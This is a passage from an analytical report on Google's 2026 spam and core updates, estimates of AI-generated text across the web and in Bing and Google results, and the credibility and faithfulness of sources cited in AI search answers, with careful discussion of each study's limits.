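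Secrecy about the test queries does not justify leaving out the share of bad results before the update. The raters' guidelines are already public, and spammers would gain little from learning that the share had fallen from, say, 3% to 1.65%. Without the starting share, the 45% reduction is Google's report on its own work, which nobody outside the company can check. It is reasonable to believe that Google removed some bad pages, but the figure does not show that search became noticeably better.

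### Spam updates in 2026

Google ran four spam updates between March and October 2026 and at least three core updates over the year. The dates below come from Rijo's *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion* (2026), Google's status dashboard and, for November, Schwartz's *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026).

| Update | Start | Length of rollout |
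|---|---|---|
| March spam update | 24 March | about 19.5 hours |
| March core update | 27 March | 12 days |
| May core update | 21 May | 12 days |
| June spam update | 24 June | 2 days |
| August spam update | 18 August | under 3 days |
| September spam update | 24 September | nearly 14 days |
| November core update | 10 November | 14 days |

The time between the starts of successive spam updates fell from 92 days to 55 and then to 37. Google may have been working harder against spam, or more spam may have been getting past its ordinary ranking systems. Both explanations are likely, and the dates alone are not enough to distinguish them. Earlier updates had often worked only for a while, so spammers repeatedly returning would also explain the frequent updates.

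Google seldom explains what a spam update is for. Its dashboard entry for the *August 2026 spam update* (2026) states only that it applied worldwide and to all languages, so outsiders tried to work out the target from the sites that lost rankings. On 25 August, Roger Montti collected their impressions in Search Engine Journal's *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*. One X user had seen all kinds of sites that publish automatically with AI tools fall, while some that had started with hand-made posts and automated later survived. Another thought Google was targeting mass production, not AI. But members of a private Facebook group said their AI-written pages had done better after the update. These reports are anecdotes, and the first X user warned that the sample was small. Montti concluded only that AI pages made to exploit search trends might have been one target,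 which is a weaker claim than the headline makes.

GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), by the consultant Glenn Gabe, describes four unnamed sites that had lost heavily. One combined templates with AI text in a field where bad information can do serious harm, and it vanished from the results for more than 200,000 queries. Another had built its whole catalogue from Amazon's data and added long passages of text. An AI-text detector, which estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote a text, rated those passages as almost certainly machine-written. A third had 250,000 pages and sent visitors who clicked on its links to an even riskier site.

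The remaining site resembled the bicycle chain with too few records. It had more than 1.5 million pages in Google's index, about 85% of them templated product pages that mostly repeated information available elsewhere. The rest included contributions from users that looked genuine to Gabe, but the site lost visibility in all its sections. If Gabe is right about the cause, the templated pages reduced the visibility of the better pages too.

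All four of Gabe's sites had published on a large scale, but he reports AI text on only two, which fits a rule that applies regardless of how publishers make their pages. This is still a consultant's interpretation, however. Gabe found the sites because they had dropped in Google's results, and some had come to him for help. To show that mass production caused the losses, he would also need to examine similar sites that kept their rankings.

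### AI answers and the advice to check by hand

In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover the answers its AI writes above or instead of the ordinary results, and its general definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate those answers. The AI answers draw on pages from the same index as ordinary results, and Google's system may split a question into several related searches to write one. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. Publishers who know this may be tempted to produce a separate page for each search. In its guide to AI features, announced in a post on 15 May (Google, 2026), Google warned that doing so mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers violates its rule on scaled content abuse.

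On 1 October, Google added to its guidance that it is "critical to manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publication. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) quotes this sentence and reports that Google extended the advice to page titles, descriptions and the text attached to images. Following the advice would make mass production much more expensive, since checking 2,000 pages at ten minutes each takes 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. But the advice is not part of the spam policies, so skipping the check does not by itself break a rule. Google also has no obvious way to tell whether a person has checked a page, unless the page contains mistakes.

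Three days later, Lily Ray predicted that Google would soon release one of its larger ranking updates, citing this advice and the run of spam updates. Ray admitted that nobody outside Google knew when it would come or what it would target. Rijo points out that Ray has a commercial interest in the subject, having spent much of 2026 working with companies that Google had penalised or demoted.

A core update did follow on 10 November. Google called it "a regular update" in its announcement, which Schwartz quoted in *Google November 2026 Core Update Rolling Out* (2026). Since Google had already released core updates in March and May, another one in the autumn does little to confirm the forecast. In *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (2026), published on 3 December, the columnist Dan Taylor nevertheless compared it to Panda, Google's campaign against thin, mass-produced articles in the early 2010s.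 He focused on templated sections of websites that had lost visibility. Google has not confirmed this interpretation. Even if it is correct, the sites that fell in November did not necessarily break the rule on scaled content abuse, because a core update can demote pages that comply with every policy.

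## How much AI text searchers meet, and whether search has got worse

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most careful count so far of AI text across the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots, and estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

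The 24% figure covers only pages that a crawler can reach and that have at least 500 characters of text, which leaves out most social media. It also includes pages that a person wrote and a language model then revised, so it doesn't measure spam.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

To make an estimate from a detector's results, the group needed to know how often the detector wrongly flags human text and how often it misses AI text. They measured the false positive rate on 30 snapshots from before 2022, counting every flag as a mistake because the web then held very little AI text. Their main detector, an open version of a commercial product called Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages. They measured the miss rate on collections of texts of known origin. In one large collection, the detector caught 72% of the fully AI-written texts in English but only 36% of those in other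 languages.

Suppose the detector flags 25% of a set of English pages. It correctly flags 72% of AI pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages, so if the true share of AI pages is *x*, then 0.25 = 0.72*x* + 0.045(1 − *x*), and *x* is about 30%. The group's statistical model uses a more elaborate version of this calculation for each combination of language, page length, type of domain and position in the web's network of links.

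Visokay and colleagues' range of 22.9% to 24.4% looks too narrow. Much of their labelled AI text came from 2023 models, and detectors often miss text from newer ones. They also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on the English pages, but according to their fitted model it could barely tell AI pages from human ones, so the estimate depends mainly on one detector. Most of the known weaknesses make the estimate too low. For example, the method would count Grenfell's 2021 GPT-3 pages as human if any were in the sample.

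Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported a much higher figure from the marketing agency Graphite, which found that the share of online articles written mainly by AI had stayed near 50% for more than a year. Graphite counted newly published articles in English, whereas the 24% covers old and new pages of every kind and language. Among English-only pages, Visokay and colleagues found 32.8%. Even if AI's share of new articles stays at half, its share of all pages would still rise as old pages disappear, so the plateau and the growth can both be real. But if detectors are missing more of the newest models' text, the plateau could partly reflect detection errors.

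### Why a share of the web is not a share of what people see

Most web pages get few visitors, and AI text is most common on domains that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score based on how many other domains link to a domain and how important those domains are. On the roughly 900 highest-ranked domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. On the lowest-ranked 90% of domains, which include small businesses and personal sites, the share was 27.5%.

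PageRank also approximates how much time a person who followed links at random would spend on each domain. That person would spend about 30% of their time on the most central domains, which have only 4% of pages. If the rates of AI text in the middle groups fall between the published figures for the groups around them, the person would find AI text on roughly 16% to 21% of the pages they visited, rather than 24%. This is only a rough guide to search, because people type particular queries and click mostly on the top few results.

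### Mostly AI-written sites in Bing's results

For *DeGenTWeb*, He, Govindan and colleagues (2026) searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 wikiHow how-to articles between February and August 2025 and collected the top 20 results for each. Their method classifies a whole site from 15 of its pages, after removing menus, lists, short texts and passages repeated across the site. The detector Binoculars scores each page, and a simple classifier uses the spread of scores to determine whether the site is mostly AI-written. The result for a site can be correct even when the detector gets some pages wrong, because it tends to get more pages right than wrong.

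The results linked to 59,046 sites, of which 18,169 had enough suitable pages to classify. Of these, 13.6% were mostly AI-written. At least one such site appeared in the top 10 for 43.8% of queries and in the top 20 for 63.5%.

The mostly AI-written sites were less dominant than those last two percentages suggest. The 2,470 sites averaged 6.1 links each in the results, or about 15,000 out of a possible 200,000, which is roughly 1.5 results in every 20. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation treats all the unclassified sites, more than two-thirds of the total, as human-written.

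Among the sites in Bing's top 20 results, those that were mostly AI-written ranked almost as high as the others, with a median rank of 12 against 11. This comparison does not measure how many other AI-written sites Bing had pushed below the top 20 or removed.

Many of the sites had taken over an older web address. Two-thirds had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023, and a third of those had been unused, parked or dormant before ChatGPT's release. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted blog posts on topics from weather to tattoos. This resembles the expired domain abuse that Google banned in 2024. Most of the other old sites had apparently changed how they produced their text. Binoculars flagged 5.4% of the pages they published before ChatGPT and 65.3% of those published after.

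The group also found signs of common ownership in a combined set of sites from Bing's results and Common Crawl. Among mostly AI-written sites that carried Google's AdSense advertising, 17.3% shared an account number with another site, about twice the rate for other sites. One account collected the advertising income from 18 sites, which had more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another 32 sites had identical designs and no ads, but linked to sites in a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings.

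### One flagged site in six

When AI-written sites are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can be wrong about many of the sites it flags. *DeGenTWeb* gives the example of a web where 5% of sites are mostly AI-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. Out of 10,000 sites, 500 are AI-written and 9,500 are human. Even if the detector catches all 500, it also flags 95 human sites, so about one in six of its 595 flags is wrong.

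In the group's own tests, the method wrongly flagged about 0.12% of human sites. At that rate, false alarms would account for around 20 of the 2,470 sites in Bing's results. But the test sites date from 2014, and human writing on the web may have changed since.

Missed sites are a bigger problem. In September 2026, after the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder, the group used it to make 67 sites, and their method missed every one. It also missed all the test sites they made with several of the newest language models. Pangram's commercial detector caught all the new Wix sites, but would have cost more than $100,000 per 100,000 sites, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He, Govindan and colleagues therefore treat their counts as lower bounds. The Bing figure is probably less of an undercount than any count from 2026 would be, because the method caught nearly all the sites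 the group made with Wix's older builder in April 2025.

### Counts of Google's results

Findings about Bing may not apply to Google. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the two engines' ordinary results for 100 queries on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists). Google and Bing scored 0.14, while two runs of the same Google search scored 0.86. The available counts of AI text in Google's results all come from companies with a commercial interest in the answer.

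According to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026), Graphite found in October 2025 that people had written 86% of the articles in Google Search, which leaves 14% for AI. Graphite had put the AI share at 12% in May 2024. The company sells marketing help, so it has reason to welcome evidence that cheap AI articles rank badly.

Originality.ai keeps a running count, *Amount of AI Content in Google Search Results*, and the Hindi edition of that page lists 17.31% for September 2025. The company sells an AI-text detector, so it benefits when customers worry about AI text.

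For its latest study, *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content*, Ahrefs collected a million top-10 results from 100,000 Google searches in June 2026. Its AI-text detector marked 5.3% of the pages in the top three positions as entirely AI-generated, but only about 150,000 of the million pages had enough text to assess. Ahrefs sells the detector as part of its SEO software, and many of its customers want to know whether they can safely publish AI text. *Google's Top 10 Reveals the Real AI Content Advantage*, an article from the marketing firm TechWyse, appears to describe the same study.

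| Count | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite, May 2024 | Articles in Google Search | 12% AI-generated |
| The Star on Graphite, October 2025 | Articles in Google Search | 14% AI-generated |
| Originality.ai, September 2025 | Top Google results | 17.31% AI |
| Ahrefs, 2025 | Top 20 results for 100,000 queries | 4.6% "pure AI", 86.5% with some AI text |
| TechWyse on Ahrefs, June 2026 | Top three results with enough text | 5.3% entirely AI |

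The 2025 Ahrefs figures, reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Be Careful With Google When Publishing AI Content* (2025), depend heavily on how AI content is defined. In the same set of pages, 4.6% count as AI content if all of the text must be AI-generated, and 86.5% count if only part of it must be. The two Ahrefs studies used different samples and categories, so the rise from 4.6% to 5.3% does not show a trend.

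In Graphite's data, AI-generated text makes up 14% of the articles in Google but about half of new articles. Some of this gap probably exists because pages that rank well are often years old, and many date from before ChatGPT, so the gap doesn't show on its own that Google filters out most AI text.

Ahrefs found that pages with little or moderate AI text appeared in search results two to three times as often as pages with a lot. Graphite likewise found that AI articles tend to rank lower. Neither finding shows that Google penalises AI text itself, because publishers who rely heavily on AI may also have weaker sites. Search Engine Journal points out that Ahrefs did not assess the originality or factual accuracy of the pages it sampled.

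### Four ways to judge quality

None of these counts can show whether search serves people less well, because they don't measure whether pages are correct. A mostly AI-written page may explain how to unblock a sink more accurately than a human-written one.

Google's own main measure of search quality relies on human raters. Its "information satisfaction" (IS) score turns their judgements into a number from 0 to 100. The score is described in Judge Amit Mehta's August 2024 ruling in *United States v. Google*, which found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google's Pandu Nayak testified at the trial that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. Google can use the score to compare two versions of its ranking on the same queries, but raters judge queries that other people typed and may not notice a fluent mistake. A rater who doesn't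 know Excel well could easily have approved Causal's article about a feature that does not exist. Google does not publish yearly scores, so outsiders cannot check them for a decline.

Clicks come in enormous numbers from people with real needs, but they are hard to interpret. Someone who doesn't click may have given up or may have read the answer on the results page. People also click on whatever is at the top, and a confident headline can draw clicks to a bad page.

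In a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), Google's AI answers, called AI Overviews, reduced clicks on the ordinary results by 38%, with no compensating gain in participants' reported satisfaction. The fall in clicks alone would suggest that the ordinary results had become far less useful, but people were about as satisfied as before.

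Satisfaction surveys are useful because they record searchers' own opinions, but a satisfied searcher may have believed a false answer. Expectations also change, so someone used to chatbots may be less happy in 2026 with results that would have pleased them in 2016.

Outside researchers can check what searchers overlook, such as whether a claim is true or a site is reputable. So far they have mostly measured features of pages, as the German study did with affiliate links on product reviews. A more direct test would be to give people the same kinds of task every year and record how many found a correct answer, and how quickly. Without such data, neither the common belief that search as a whole has got worse nor Google's denial is well supported.

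### Spam or commercial choices

Complaints about Google are older than ChatGPT, so AI text cannot explain all of them. Another explanation is that Google let quality slip because doing so made money, or at least lost none. Edward Zitron argued this in *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (2024), using emails from 2019 that became public through the antitrust trial. Google's advertising side worried about weak search revenue and wanted more queries. Ben Gomes, then head of search, objected that the search team was becoming too involved with ads. He also warned that Google could easily increase queries by making search worse, for example by turning off spelling correction. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had run advertising, took over search the following year. Zitron also suspected that a core update in March 2019 had undone earlier work against spam.

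Google called the claim about the update baseless speculation. It said the update, like all core updates, was meant to improve results, and that its advertising systems do not affect organic results. The emails do not contradict this. They show pressure for more queries and Gomes's resistance to it, but no decision to make the ranking worse.

Mehta's ruling gives stronger evidence about incentives. It describes a 2020 study in which Google found that it would not lose search revenue if it made search significantly worse. Mehta took this as a sign of monopoly power, since a company with serious competitors would expect to lose customers. But the study does not show that Google lowered quality, and Mehta called Google's search engine the best in the industry in the same ruling.

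The two explanations are compatible. A company that loses little money when results get worse has less reason to spend heavily on fighting spam, although Google's many spam updates show that it does spend something. To separate the causes, researchers would need Google's IS scores over many years and a record of which changes it made for commercial reasons, neither of which is public.

### AI answers and the pages behind them

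A growing number of searchers read an AI-written answer before any ordinary result. These answers cite web pages, so AI text on those pages can reach people who never click through to them. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They retrieved the text of 19,154 cited sources and ran it through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which marked 15.2% of the sources as highly likely to be AI-written.

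Including a small further group that Pangram rated as likely AI, the share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Copilot draws on Bing, so its high figure fits the finding that Bing ranked mostly AI-written sites almost as high as others. The true shares are probably higher for all four, because Pangram missed about 31% of the 105 articles the researchers tested it on, all from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated.

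Xu and colleagues studied the reputation of the sites cited in Google's AI Overviews, rather than who wrote the text. In March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending queries on Google, and 13.7% produced an AI Overview. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, based on ratings by experts and the public, the domains cited in the Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the accompanying first-page results. Almost 30% of the cited domains did not appear in those first-page results.

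AI Overviews' advantage in credibility is less certain than it looks, because the scale covered only 60% of the cited pages and 49% of the ordinary results. A reputable domain can also publish AI text. An earlier study by Aral and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues discuss, used broader credibility categories, however, and found that AI Overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely than ordinary results to cite popular, government or educational sites. For questions about politicians, the share of rated sources with questionable credibility was slightly higher in AI Overviews (11.4%) than in ordinary results (10.6%). Whether AI Overviews cite more credible sources seems to depend on the queries and the rating scale.

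Good sources do not guarantee a faithful summary either. Xu and colleagues split the Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and used a language model to compare each with the cited pages. The pages contradicted or disagreed about 4.1% of the claims and did not mention another 7.0%. Overviews with more credible sources were little more faithful to them.
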